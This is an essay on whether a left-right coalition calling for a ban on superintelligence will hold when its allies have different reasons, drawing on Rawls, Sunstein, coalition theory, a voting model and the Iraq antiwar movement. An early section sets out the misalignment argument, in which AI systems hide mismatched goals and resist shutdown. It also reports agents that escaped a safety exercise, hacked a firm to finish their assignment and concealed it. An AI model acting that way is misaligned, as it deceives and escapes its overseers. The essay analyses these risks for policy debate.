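# Whether AI safety coalitions hold when allies agree on policy but not on reasons

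## The alliance against superintelligence and the doubt about it

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human minds at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but the largest AI companies are working towards it, and since 2025 a growing number of public figures have asked governments to forbid it. They are an unusually mixed group. The first two dozen names on the list of people who endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include Steve Bannon, once chief strategist to President Donald Trump; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; the consumer advocate Ralph Nader; the president of the National Association of Evangelicals; and the head of a teachers' union. They also include two computer scientists, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. One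 of the declaration's 33 principles is a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an advocacy nonprofit founded in 2014, issued the declaration. Reuters names Elon Musk and the software programmer Jaan Tallinn among FLI's early supporters. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, FLI's head of communications, Ben Cumming, said there was no other issue on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, was not on the list of endorsers in May 2026. On 3 September 2026, he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced their own bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator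 had rules in place. Twelve days later, he and Bannon spoke one after the other at an FLI event in Washington.

The members of this alliance support the same policy for quite different reasons, and some of those reasons rest on circumstances that could change within a year. Someone who opposes superintelligence only because they distrust the people building it would have no reason left if people they trust took over. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, by the AI-policy writer Anton Leicht, raised a similar doubt in 2025, before most of the alliance had formed. It argued that a popular movement against AI would have to draw on fears about jobs, inequality and technology in general, and that those fears could take over the movement because they are easier to campaign on. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the opposite advice, arguing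 that people worried about concentrated power can build a coalition on that common ground even where their reasons only partly overlap.

### The misalignment argument

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The researchers in the alliance mostly start from there. Their case, the misalignment argument, is that superintelligence built with present methods would probably escape human control, whoever builds it. In brief it runs like this:

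1. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's goals into its code. They train it, which means that an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its output scores well on chosen tasks. A good score shows that the system behaves as its makers want on those tasks. It does not show what the system is aiming at, and nobody can yet read that reliably from the numbers.
2. A system may therefore come out of training with a goal that happened to produce good scores but differs from the one its makers had in mind.
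3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has more money and computing power. A system that can plan would have reason to avoid shutdown, and to hide the mismatch from people who might correct it.
4. With a weak system, the makers can notice the fault and retrain. A superintelligence would be better than its makers at planning, hacking and persuasion, the skills they would need to stop it, so they might get no second attempt.

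The argument does not depend on who owns the system. Companies in California and Beijing train their systems in much the same way, and a model that talks like a progressive has gone through the same kind of training as one that talks like a conservative. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species and think the forecasts overrate existing technology. That objection concerns current systems and timing more than the argument against superintelligence, which is about a machine that does not yet exist. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which over a thousand OpenAI agents got out of a safety exercise, hacked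 the AI firm Hugging Face to complete their assignment and tried to hide the cheating. This supports the claim that trained systems may pursue a result by means their makers have forbidden, and conceal it. It is weaker evidence that people could not stop a more capable system, because people did discover these agents. But in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' office complains that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

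The argument would fail on its own terms if there were a proven method for knowing what a trained system is aiming at and correcting it. FLI's statements allow for this, since the ban they propose would end once scientists agreed that superintelligence was controllable.

Definitions of superintelligence differ. Kumar (2025), in *What is AI 'superintelligence'*, gives the usual meaning, a system that outperforms humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets a lower bar, covering any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". Many people would call a system that matches human performance artificial general intelligence (AGI), and on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model, Astra,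 might qualify as AGI. Read literally, the ban might therefore cover products already on the market. Allies who want to hurt the companies may welcome that, while those worried only about loss of control may think the ban is broader than their argument requires.

### Other reasons for the same demand

Other allies have reasons that somebody could satisfy without solving the control problem at all.

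Distrust of the companies is Bannon's main theme. His podcast, *War Room*, is a leading outlet of the populist right, which is hostile to elites and large technology firms. He has used it to call the heads of the AI firms the "four horsemen of the apocalypse" and, as Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) reported, to accuse them of acting for money, power and their own eternal life. He told Blaze Media that the question was who runs the country, the "tech bros" or the American people. At the Washington event he told the audience "We're not doomers" (people who expect AI to destroy humanity), according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

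Friendly owners would remove the objection to who owns AI, and for some people public ownership would too. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* that Sanders, who also attacks "oligarchs", met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for an hour to talk about public ownership of AI. Public ownership would answer Sanders's complaint about oligarchs but not his complaint about control. Because he makes both, he looks like a safer ally than his rhetoric about billionaires alone would suggest. The alliance has already lost one famous member in this or a similar way. Musk signed FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training and then, as Dawn recalled, joined the race with his own laboratory, xAI.

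Cultural or political bias is a narrower grievance. Some conservatives object to AI because they expect the models, or the firms behind them, to treat conservatives unfairly. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has written a federal AI bill with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", as quoted in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. On the left the worry is discrimination, which Leicht counts among the causes that could take over a safety movement. Either group would lose its objection to an AI that shared its views. Companies could make that change with little effort, because adjusting how a model talks about politics is far easier than establishing a superintelligent system's goals. If the misalignment argument is right, the group would still face the same danger after its complaint was resolved.

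Religious objections go deeper than either. Bannon says that the AI executives do not believe in the tenets of the "Judeo-Christian West". Daniel Cochrane, a technology-policy expert at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told The Daily Signal that the quarrel over AI is about what a human being is, and that people who hold humans to be "both soul and body" will judge the technology differently from people who think human nature is programmable. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, signed FLI's earlier call for a prohibition in October 2025, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. A change of teaching would remove a religious premise like these. Churches seldom change their teaching fast, but a different reading of the same teaching could come much sooner.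 For example, a pastor might decide that scripture forbids treating a machine as a person but allows a very capable tool. Moore was also one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, so his faith and his political loyalty may one day conflict.

The unions on the declaration's list, among them the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and much of the populist right oppose superintelligence because they fear job losses. Bannon told The Daily Signal that Trump was losing young voters partly because they fear that AI will take their work. Joe Allen, who wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book against transhumanism, told the same site that AI could not yet take their work but that continued progress would make job losses drastic. Allen endorsed the declaration for Humans First, an advocacy group, and several of its staff also signed. Payments to displaced workers, or a share in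 the companies' profits, could remove this reason for opposition. The compensation would have to be generous and people would have to believe that it would last, so a government could not arrange it overnight, but it could win over one union or one region at a time.

The number of supporters who hold each premise matters as much as how firm the premise is. In the polling that accompanied the October 2025 statement, 30 per cent of American adults thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. A majority also accepted extinction and loss of control as a "very good reason" to hold back. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to human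 relationships. Both findings can be true if people accept the misalignment argument when a pollster presents it but do not act on it unprompted. In that case, most of the alliance's potential supporters would join because of concerns that money or a change of ownership could resolve.

Most of the prominent allies, however, have more than one reason. Bannon has cited distrust, religion, jobs and hostility to China. Losing one of these reasons may change what such a person emphasizes without changing the policy he supports.

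### Two predictions

If the doubt is sound, it leads to two predictions. The first is that allies will leave when a leader they trust backs the industry. Political scientists use the term cue-taking for voters adopting the position of a leader or party they trust. It should work best on allies who distrust the industry's owners, because a trusted leader's endorsement can persuade them that the owners are friendly after all. Here that leader is Trump, and the people he listens to include the tech right, the technology investors and executives allied with him who favour fast AI development. The Daily Signal's list includes the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backed a $100 million political fund against strict AI rules, and David Sacks, who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI. Bannon told the site that on paper this camp was by far the strongest in Trump's coalition. Leicht,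 in *The Devil You Know*, thinks it is politically embattled.

An early test went against the prediction. When Trump ordered his attorney general in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, two Republicans, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, objected. But cue-taking is a theory about voters, and DeSantis and Hawley are politicians with their own positions to defend. Trump gave a much stronger cue in September 2026, when he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

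The second prediction is that allies will leave when China becomes the reason to go ahead. They can leave without giving up their original reason for opposing superintelligence, if competition with China matters more to them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Responsible Statecraft, has argued that the real threat to AI safety is another nation setting the global standard. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposes a moratorium because he says China would overtake the United States. How an ally should respond depends on why they oppose superintelligence. Someone who fears hostile owners can reasonably prefer an American superintelligence to a Chinese one, and the more they distrust Beijing, the stronger their case for hurrying. Someone who accepts the misalignment argument gains nothing from that choice, since neither country would control the superintelligence it built. According to Broadband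 Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, Max Tegmark of FLI took this side at a meeting Sanders held with scientists from both countries, saying that legalising such a thing because of China "makes absolutely no sense".

Sanders and Bannon already want different policies on China. According to WKAR, Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a pause by treaty with Beijing, while Bannon wants to deny China American chips and knowledge and to send Chinese nationals home from American laboratories. Curi (2026) observed in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that the speakers in Washington agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but much less on what those should be. An ally might therefore leave the coalition without announcing it. He could keep calling for control of AI while his demand moved from a ban on building superintelligence to a ban on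 exporting the means to build it, and a count of signatures would not show the change.

Most of the evidence on both predictions is American. The alliance has members elsewhere, such as the former Irish president Mary Robinson, but the US president, the polls and most of the churches and unions at issue are American. Two parties divide the electorate in the United States, and the leading AI companies are based there. A government with no such companies to protect would probably find the argument about China less persuasive, and its voters may not take their views on technology from a single leader.

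## Theories of agreement without shared reasons, from Rawls to the first AI proposals

Political theorists have long asked how people who disagree about God, morality and the purpose of life can live under the same laws. Several argued that people can agree on a conclusion without agreeing on the reasons for it, but they disagreed about what such an agreement should cover and what would make it last. The first writers to propose coalitions on AI policy later borrowed from them.

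### Rawls and the shift in power

The American philosopher John Rawls developed the best-known theory of agreement without shared reasons. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) starts from the observation that free societies always contain conflicting religions and philosophies, and that only oppression could make everybody accept one of them. A constitution therefore needs the support of people with many different convictions and cannot rest on a single faith or philosophy. Rawls asked whether that support could be more than a truce.

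Rawls calls such a truce a *modus vivendi*, an agreement that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it advantageous. The typical case is a treaty between two states with opposed interests. The negotiators look for terms that neither state would gain by breaking. Each state keeps the treaty because doing so serves its national interest, which includes a reputation for honouring treaties. Both remain ready to pursue their goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

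Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants are a historical example of agreement without shared reasons. Both faiths held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They might agree to tolerate each other, but only because neither side could win. If either faith became dominant, its members would stop tolerating the other. This would not make them hypocrites, since they had always believed that heresy should be suppressed and had only lacked the strength.

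An overlapping consensus is an agreement each side supports from within its own moral view, so that it survives shifts of power. Rawls imagines three groups who all support the same principles of justice. One has a religious doctrine that leads to toleration. Another follows a moral philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, which values freedom for its own reasons. The third has no wider doctrine and thinks that political values like fairness are normally weighty enough by themselves. He compares the shared principles to theorems reachable from different starting points. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online reference work for law students, gives the more familiar example of Catholics, who might accept such principles because of their natural law tradition, and secular humanists, who might accept them on other grounds.

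Rawls tells the two kinds of agreement apart by asking whether people would keep supporting the agreement if their own view became dominant. His three groups would, but the sixteenth-century faiths would not.

Applied to the alliance against superintelligence, the test is whether each ally, such as Steve Bannon, would still want the ban if his own side ran the laboratories. Anyone who accepts the misalignment argument has to say yes, as does anyone who believes that building a mind superior to a human one is wrong in itself. Someone who objects only to the present owners may well say no, even if the objection is sincere and moral.

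Rawls's test is narrower than the question about AI because it covers only shifts of power and assumes that each group's beliefs stay the same. A union that accepts compensation for lost jobs may change its position even if the same people still govern. The researchers could also leave if somebody solved the control problem, but that would do no harm because the danger would be gone. The worry is about allies who leave while the danger remains.

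Rawls thinks a society can include people who treat toleration as a truce, provided they are a small minority and likely to remain one, because the majority can then be confident that power will stay with those who support toleration for its own sake. He also thinks a truce can develop into principled support. People's moral views are usually loose enough to leave room for new commitments, and after living under fair institutions for a long time, they may come to value those institutions directly. But he is describing a process that takes generations, and OpenAI has said it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which leaves an alliance on superintelligence very little time to develop in this way.

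Ferrara, in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, adds a caution about using the idea of overlapping consensus at all. Rawls meant it as an ideal to strive for, or a yardstick for judging real societies, and he applied it to the basic institutions of a constitutional democracy. A campaign for one law is much narrower. Its members need not agree on justice in general and may oppose each other on everything else. The idea is still useful as a yardstick for judging which members would keep their word if they no longer needed the others.

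Rawls says in the same paper that agreement on principles is worthless unless people also agree on how to weigh evidence and decide whether the principles are satisfied. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* makes the end of its ban depend partly on broad scientific agreement, so the signatories would need a common view of which scientists count and what would convince them. A signatory who distrusts the companies may reject any laboratory's evidence, while one who trusts a friendly president may accept the word of the experts he appoints, so the two could disagree completely about when the condition for ending the ban has been met.

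### Sunstein and agreement on particulars

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein looked for agreement at a less abstract level. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) describes how judges and others in legal disputes settle cases when they differ on fundamental principles. They agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, and they say no more than the case requires. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more particular. For example, people can support a law that protects endangered species for different reasons. Some believe we have duties to nature, others care about stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

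Besides saving time, Sunstein argues, these agreements make a society more stable and let people show respect for each other, because nobody has to declare that an opponent's deepest convictions are false. A party that loses under a narrow ruling loses only that case and can hope to win the next. Narrow rulings also leave room for moral opinion to develop, since they do not commit the law to one complete theory. His Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, open with a passage from John Stuart Mill on how people who differ about the ultimate standard of conduct often agree about secondary aims. Sunstein suggests that such agreements matter in democratic discussion as well as in court.

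In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) distinguishes agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract formulas. His examples of formulas are freedom of speech and equality under the law, which people can accept while disagreeing about what they require. Such formulas help a country adopt a constitution, but living under it depends on agreement about particular doctrines and practices.

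The demand that AI be safe is a formula of this kind. A rule that no company may train a system using more than a stated amount of computing power without a licence is a particular practice, and allies can check whether a government has adopted it. The call to ban superintelligence lies in between. It is worded as a definite rule, but its meaning depends on whether legislators choose the usual definition of superintelligence or the lower bar that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar set.

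Sunstein accepts that people can reach such agreements on an unjust result, and that they sometimes need a general theory to notice the injustice or to treat similar cases alike. For a political coalition, the trouble tends to come with the next decision. Suppose Congress took up a ban on superintelligence and someone proposed exempting a government laboratory. An ally who opposes the companies might welcome the amendment because it would take the technology away from them, while one who accepts the misalignment argument would see the same dangerous project go ahead under a different owner. Their agreement on the original bill would not help them settle this, because it left out the reasons that now matter.

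Judges face this problem less often than legislators do. A court can decide a case narrowly and stop, but legislators amend a bill before they pass it, officials interpret it afterwards, and later majorities can repeal it. Each stage raises questions that the text leaves open.

### What holds a political coalition together

Rawls and Sunstein mostly ask what kind of agreement is worth having, while the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith asked what holds real coalitions together. They developed the advocacy coalition framework from the 1980s on. As Sabatier and Weible explain in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, it deals with problems that involve conflicting goals, technical disputes and several levels of government. Legislators, officials, campaigners and researchers can belong to the same coalition. According to the definition quoted in the textbook chapter *Advocacy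 Coalitions*, its members share basic values, beliefs about causes and perceptions of the problem, and they coordinate their activity over time.

The framework sorts beliefs into three layers. The deep core is a person's most general values, such as how to rank liberty against equality or what a human being is. These values apply to every subject, and people change them about as rarely as they change religion. The policy core applies them to one field and covers how serious the problem is, what causes it, and whether government or the market should deal with it. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as which agency should run tests and how large its budget should be. People give up secondary beliefs fairly easily, often to protect their policy core.

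Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith thought that a shared policy core keeps a coalition together, even when its members differ on the deep core and bargain over the details. They expected the line-up of allies and opponents in a major dispute to stay fairly stable for a decade or so. They rejected the view that politics consists of coalitions of convenience, in which groups combine for one vote to serve their short-term interests and then regroup for the next.

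The alliance against superintelligence does not fit neatly into either picture. Its members have very different deep cores, but they mostly agree that the problem is serious, and they support a ban. Later versions of the framework count a shared idea of how government should handle a field as part of the policy core, so this support gives them something durable in common. They disagree about the cause, however. The researchers blame the training methods that all companies use, while the populists blame the people in charge. The dispute between Bannon and Sanders over China is also in the policy core, because it concerns whom the policy is supposed to restrain. On Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's account, the alliance should hold while it campaigns for the ban and come under strain once it has to write a foreign policy.

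The account may apply less well to AI than to older subjects. In a new policy field, coalitions can form before their members have settled beliefs. Some scholars call these early groupings "coalitions of convenience". Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) recommend studying a policy dispute over ten years or more, partly to see how coalitions learn from each other and from the results of past decisions. The alliance is far too young for that. Its members' beliefs may yet converge, for example if people who joined out of concern about jobs hear the misalignment argument from colleagues and adopt it. Their beliefs may also diverge as each group learns what the others want.

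Critics of the framework have objected that shared beliefs do not explain how people act together. Everyone may want a law but leave the work to somebody else. An organiser can partly make up for this, as FLI does by drafting statements and holding events that few of the signatories would have organised themselves. Meetings may keep allies in contact after their reasons begin to diverge, but an organiser can do little to keep an ally who no longer has a reason to support the policy.

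How much this matters depends on how long the alliance has to last. A coalition of convenience can pass a law as well as any other if it survives until the vote, and because laws are hard to repeal, even a short-lived majority can have lasting effects. But a ban on superintelligence would need longer-lasting support. If the misalignment argument is right, the ban has to hold until somebody solves the control problem, and AI companies would have a strong financial reason to seek exemptions in every session of Congress.

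### An illustration with a hundred seats

Suppose a bill to ban superintelligence needs 51 votes in a 100-seat legislature. Four blocs with a total of 80 seats support it: the misalignment bloc with 25, the anti-corporate bloc with 20, the religious bloc with 15, and the followers of one popular leader with 20. Suppose also that the misalignment bloc never leaves, and that each of the other three has a 0.3 probability of leaving before the vote.

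The bill can lose any one of its three allies and still pass. It gets 60 votes without the anti-corporate bloc, 60 without the leader's followers, and 65 without the religious bloc. If two allies leave, it gets at most 45 votes and fails.

Suppose the blocs decide independently, so that one bloc leaving doesn't change the chance that the others leave. The probability that all three stay is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The probability that exactly one leaves is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441, because it could be any of the three. Adding these gives the bill a probability of 0.784.

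Now suppose that a single event, with the same probability of 0.3, makes all three leave at once. The bill has a 0.70 probability of passing with 80 votes, and otherwise fails with 25. The average number of votes is still 63.5, so a campaigner who counted expected support would see no difference from the previous case.

The value of a further ally depends on the same distinction:

| Coalition | Allies decide independently | One event moves all allies |
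|---|---|---|
| Misalignment bloc alone | 0 | 0 |
| With the anti-corporate bloc and the leader's followers | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| With the religious bloc as well | 0.784 | 0.70 |

Without the religious bloc, the bill needs both of the other allies, and the probability that two independent blocs both stay is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Adding 15 religious votes raises this to 0.784, because the bill can then pass even if one ally leaves. If all the allies respond to the same event, the 15 votes don't improve the bill's chances and only enlarge the majority when it would have passed anyway. A coalition's breadth, meaning the number of groups and of different premises it includes, therefore helps most when the premises do not fail together.

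Even one shared weakness removes the advantage. Suppose the religious bloc decides independently, but the anti-corporate bloc and the leader's followers move together, as they might if the leader declared the companies patriotic and both groups believed him. If the pair leaves, the bill has at most 40 votes, whatever the religious bloc does. If the pair stays, the bill has at least 65. Its chances are again 0.70, and the same holds for any other pair, because the bill can never survive the loss of two allies. An organiser who counts three allies with three different reasons may therefore have much less protection than it seems if one event could defeat two of those reasons.

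If *p* is the probability that an ally leaves, the bill passes with probability (1 − *p*)² × (1 + 2*p*) when the allies decide separately, and with probability 1 − *p* when they move together. The first figure is higher only when *p* is below one half. Above that, independence lowers the bill's chances, because at least two allies must separately make the unlikely choice to stay, whereas a group that moves together has to make it only once. The case for breadth therefore assumes that the allies are fairly reliable.

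The misalignment bloc cannot pass the bill alone, but it needs the others less as it grows. If it persuaded six more members and grew to 31, it could pass the bill with either of the 20-seat allies. The probability of passage would then rise from 0.784 to 0.91 if the allies acted independently. If one event moved everybody, the probability would stay at 0.70, because 31 votes are still far short of the 51 needed.

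Real blocs would split, and a departure might persuade others that the cause was lost. Assuming that the misalignment bloc never leaves is also generous, since its members could change their minds about the technology or accept a weaker bill.

### The first proposals for AI

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas were among the first to apply this theory to AI policy. Their paper *Bridging the Gap* (2021) addresses a division between researchers who studied problems AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms, surveillance and disinformation, and those who studied the risks of far more capable future systems. The two groups competed for policymakers' attention, and Stix and Maas feared that public quarrels would lead officials to regard both as interest groups. Scientists had done better when they agreed on concrete goals, as opponents of anti-missile systems did before the 1972 Anti-Ballistic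 Missile Treaty.

In "Bridging the Gap" (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed an incompletely theorized agreement between people focused on AI's near-term problems and those focused on its long-term risks. They argued that such an agreement makes sense when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. They thought both conditions held for AI, because governments were already choosing the rules and concepts that would shape later policy, and nobody could prove how capable future systems would be.

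Their candidates for cooperation were fairly specific:

- Rules and habits in research that make scientists consider misuse before they publish. One group would want these because of criminals and disinformation, the other because of the eventual release of advanced systems.
- International regulation of military AI, on which activists, lawyers and FLI had already worked together.
- Protection of public debate against AI-generated disinformation, since a society that cannot establish facts will handle any danger badly.
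- Limits on technology that lets authorities shape what people see and believe. This threatens citizens now, and in the long run it could fix one generation's values in place permanently.

Besides greater influence, they expected less public confusion and laws that would stay useful whether or not AI advanced quickly. The policies on their list would have some value for both groups even if one group's forecasts were wrong. A ban on superintelligence lacks this advantage, because if nobody can build superintelligence, the ban would have little direct value for someone worried about biased algorithms.

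Stix and Maas concede three drawbacks. The agreement may be brittle, because people who bypass their disagreement don't learn where it lies, so they can't tell which future question will break the agreement, or for whom. It is also a stopgap, and settling quickly on one policy may end a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer another. Finally, if people draft the agreement carelessly, they may agree only on a vague principle, such as that developers should act responsibly, with no policy attached. Stix and Maas call this the worst of both worlds, since the groups would have given up open debate without gaining any regulation. Their remedy is to tie every agreement to concrete goals that somebody can act on.

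They also admit that the proposal is not neutral. The view that the groups should act now and argue later assumes that AI is urgent and the argument intractable, and some people would dispute both.

The 2026 alliance is more exposed to the first drawback than to the others. Its demand is definite enough to be a policy, though the wording leaves a good deal open. But Bannon and Sanders have much less in common than the participants in the 2021 proposal, who were mostly scholars who wanted responsible AI policy and differed about evidence, methods and timing. A method that suits such a group may not hold together people whose allies oppose each other on every other issue.

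In 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, Gideon Futerman, who came to the subject from work on solar geoengineering (schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight), argued for a much broader coalition that would span the political spectrum and use journalism, lawsuits and protests. He thought that the present harms that worried some researchers and the extinction risk that worried others had the same cause, a few companies with the power to impose risks on everybody without asking. On this view, if current AI is a crude imitator of text, the companies are using grand promises to excuse the damage their products do, and if it is close to superintelligence, they are gambling with human survival. Either way, he wanted slower research, less hype and more public scrutiny. He hoped that a coalition would prevent divisions among critics from letting enthusiasts for faster development prevail.

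Futerman offers the allies a common diagnosis, whereas Stix and Maas asked only for common policies. In Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's terms, he is trying to give the coalition a shared policy core. That should make the coalition more cohesive, and the diagnosis fairly describes how the companies decide what to build. But distrust of the companies is the premise that a change of owner would weaken most. If the researchers, the churches and the unions all learn to present their case as one against a few executives, a government that takes over the laboratories or appoints a trusted regulator can answer all of them at once. In the illustration with a hundred seats, allies who would otherwise have decided separately would then leave together.

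Futerman's argument is partly protected against this because some of his points would still hold if ownership changed. He also argues that it is dangerous to put any powerful AI system in charge of important decisions, and that it is better never to develop such systems because rules on their use can break down once they are built. These points are much closer to the misalignment argument than his central claim about corporate power, and a campaign that kept the slogan and dropped the details would lose them.

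One objection to his plan was that people in large coalitions reason less honestly because they avoid saying things their allies would find strange. A commenter on his essay agreed that this was probably a real drawback, but replied that a mixed group also has knowledge that no single faction has. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on whether members can disagree in public without losing their place in the coalition. That was already in dispute before the quarrel of 2025 and 2026 over how broad the movement should be.

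Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, identified a different danger, the conflationary alliance, which is held together by a word that its members use in different senses. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, Critch (2023) drew the idea from interviews in which he asked people what they meant by consciousness. He discouraged synonyms such as "awareness" and asked them to describe the process they had in mind. Some described emotions, some the sense of their own body, and some simply being awake. Nearly everyone would agree that consciousness is valuable, and Critch concluded that they could agree because they did not realise they were valuing different things.

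Some readers thought the interviews could not show that people mean different things by "consciousness". They said Critch had asked people how consciousness works and mistaken their theories for meanings of the word. People asked how a refrigerator works will also give different and often mistaken answers, but they all mean the same appliance. Critch replied that people had described coherent and quite distinct processes, and that he saw no reason to assume there was something else they had all failed to describe.

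The objection helps distinguish two kinds of AI coalition that look alike. Allies who disagree about why superintelligence is dangerous can still have the same kind of system in mind. If they know that their reasons differ and have decided to leave them alone, they have an incompletely theorized agreement in Sunstein's sense. In a conflationary alliance, the members wrongly think they want the same thing. One could tell which kind a coalition is by describing a particular system and asking each ally whether the ban should cover it. An AI that does office work as well as most employees would divide them quickly, since a union might want it banned while a researcher worried about loss of control might be content to have it tested.

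Critch has since applied the idea to the vocabulary of AI safety. He warns that anyone who recruits for a large alliance has a reason to blur words such as "safety", "alignment" and "security", because each newcomer can then take them to mean his own concern. The blurring matters because an AI that faithfully obeys its user is safe in one common sense of the word, but the user can ask it to help build another AI that nobody can control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already used "AI safety" for an aim that has little to do with control in his remark about another nation setting the global standard.

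Vague wording helps a coalition recruit but lowers its fidelity, meaning how closely its public message follows the misalignment argument. This loss may stay hidden until a government acts. For example, Congress could pass an AI safety act that protects children, compensates workers and penalizes biased models but leaves superintelligence legal. Many of the allies would then have what they asked for and could leave the coalition. The people worried about misalignment would lose their majority even though nobody had changed their mind.

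## What earlier mixed alliances did when their reasons changed

Rawls's test is whether allies would keep an agreement after power shifted in their favour. The American movement against the Iraq war faced that test when Barack Obama became president, which makes it the closest precedent for an AI safety coalition when a friendly leader takes office. Two other American campaigns faced different changes. Feminists and religious conservatives who wanted to get rid of pornography lost the only law that suited them both. Falling crime rates had made reform politically safe for conservatives and liberals who wanted fewer people in prison, but then crime stopped falling.

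### The movement against the Iraq war

On 27 January 2007, about 100,000 people gathered on the National Mall in Washington to demand that Congress end the Iraq war. Democrats had won both chambers the previous November, and most press accounts attributed the victory to anger about the war. The introduction to *Party in the Street* (Heaney and Rojas, 2015) describes Democratic members of Congress, movement leaders and film stars at the rally calling the election a mandate for peace. Within two years the largest antiwar rallies drew thousands of people, and later only hundreds.

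Heaney, a political scientist, and Rojas, a sociologist, had been surveying the demonstrators. Their article *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011) draws on 5,398 questionnaires from 2007 to 2009. Their teams collected these at 27 protests, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco, according to a University of Michigan summary, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011). They asked people about their party, their reasons for coming and their views on the war. The two researchers also interviewed 40 leaders and sat in on planning meetings, vigils and lobbying days.

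The demonstrators had quite different reasons for attending. Democrats were more likely to attend if they disliked Republicans, and members of third parties if they held radical views. Third-party members later judged Obama's handling of Iraq more harshly than Democrats, independents or even Republicans did. In January 2009, the month of Obama's inauguration, Democrats made up 37 per cent of demonstrators and members of third parties 16 per cent. By November, Democrats had fallen to 19 per cent and third-party members had risen to 34 per cent.

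Those percentages understate how many Democrats left, because the crowds were shrinking too, and they also show that other demonstrators left. If only Democrats had stayed home, a crowd of 100 that included 37 Democrats would still have had about 78 people when the Democratic share reached 19 per cent. Reason's *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement* gives the Democratic share at the movement's peak as between 36 and 54 per cent, and even a fall from 54 to 20 per cent would have shrunk the crowd by little more than two-fifths if only Democrats had left. The crowds actually shrank by over 99 per cent, from a hundred thousand to hundreds. Demonstrators who belonged neither to the Democrats nor to a third party made up 47 per cent of the crowd in both January and November 2009, so they must have been leaving about as fast as the crowd shrank.

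Heaney and Rojas can explain some of this. They identify three mechanisms: activists felt less threatened once the other party lost power, Democrats acted on their party loyalty, and the organisations that had linked different groups stopped doing so. The third mechanism could have spread the losses beyond the Democrats. The largest coalition, United for Peace and Justice, had relied on bringing moderates and radicals together, and it broke up into smaller, more radical groups after the Democrats left. It once had paid staff and a budget of more than $1 million, but by 2010, Politico reported, it had volunteers, no headquarters and less than $100,000. Someone who opposed the war for reasons unrelated to party might well have stopped marching because there was no longer a large march to join. In the hundred-seat illustration, one bloc's departure can itself lead the rest to leave.

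In *Social Movements in a Polarized America* (2015), the closing chapter of their book, Heaney and Rojas accept that activists were also exhausted and that money became scarce after the financial crisis. But they argue that exhaustion alone would not explain why the losses fell disproportionately on Democratic activists, organisations, legislators and funders. Because they surveyed people who came to protests, they could measure who was missing but could not ask those people why they had stayed at home.

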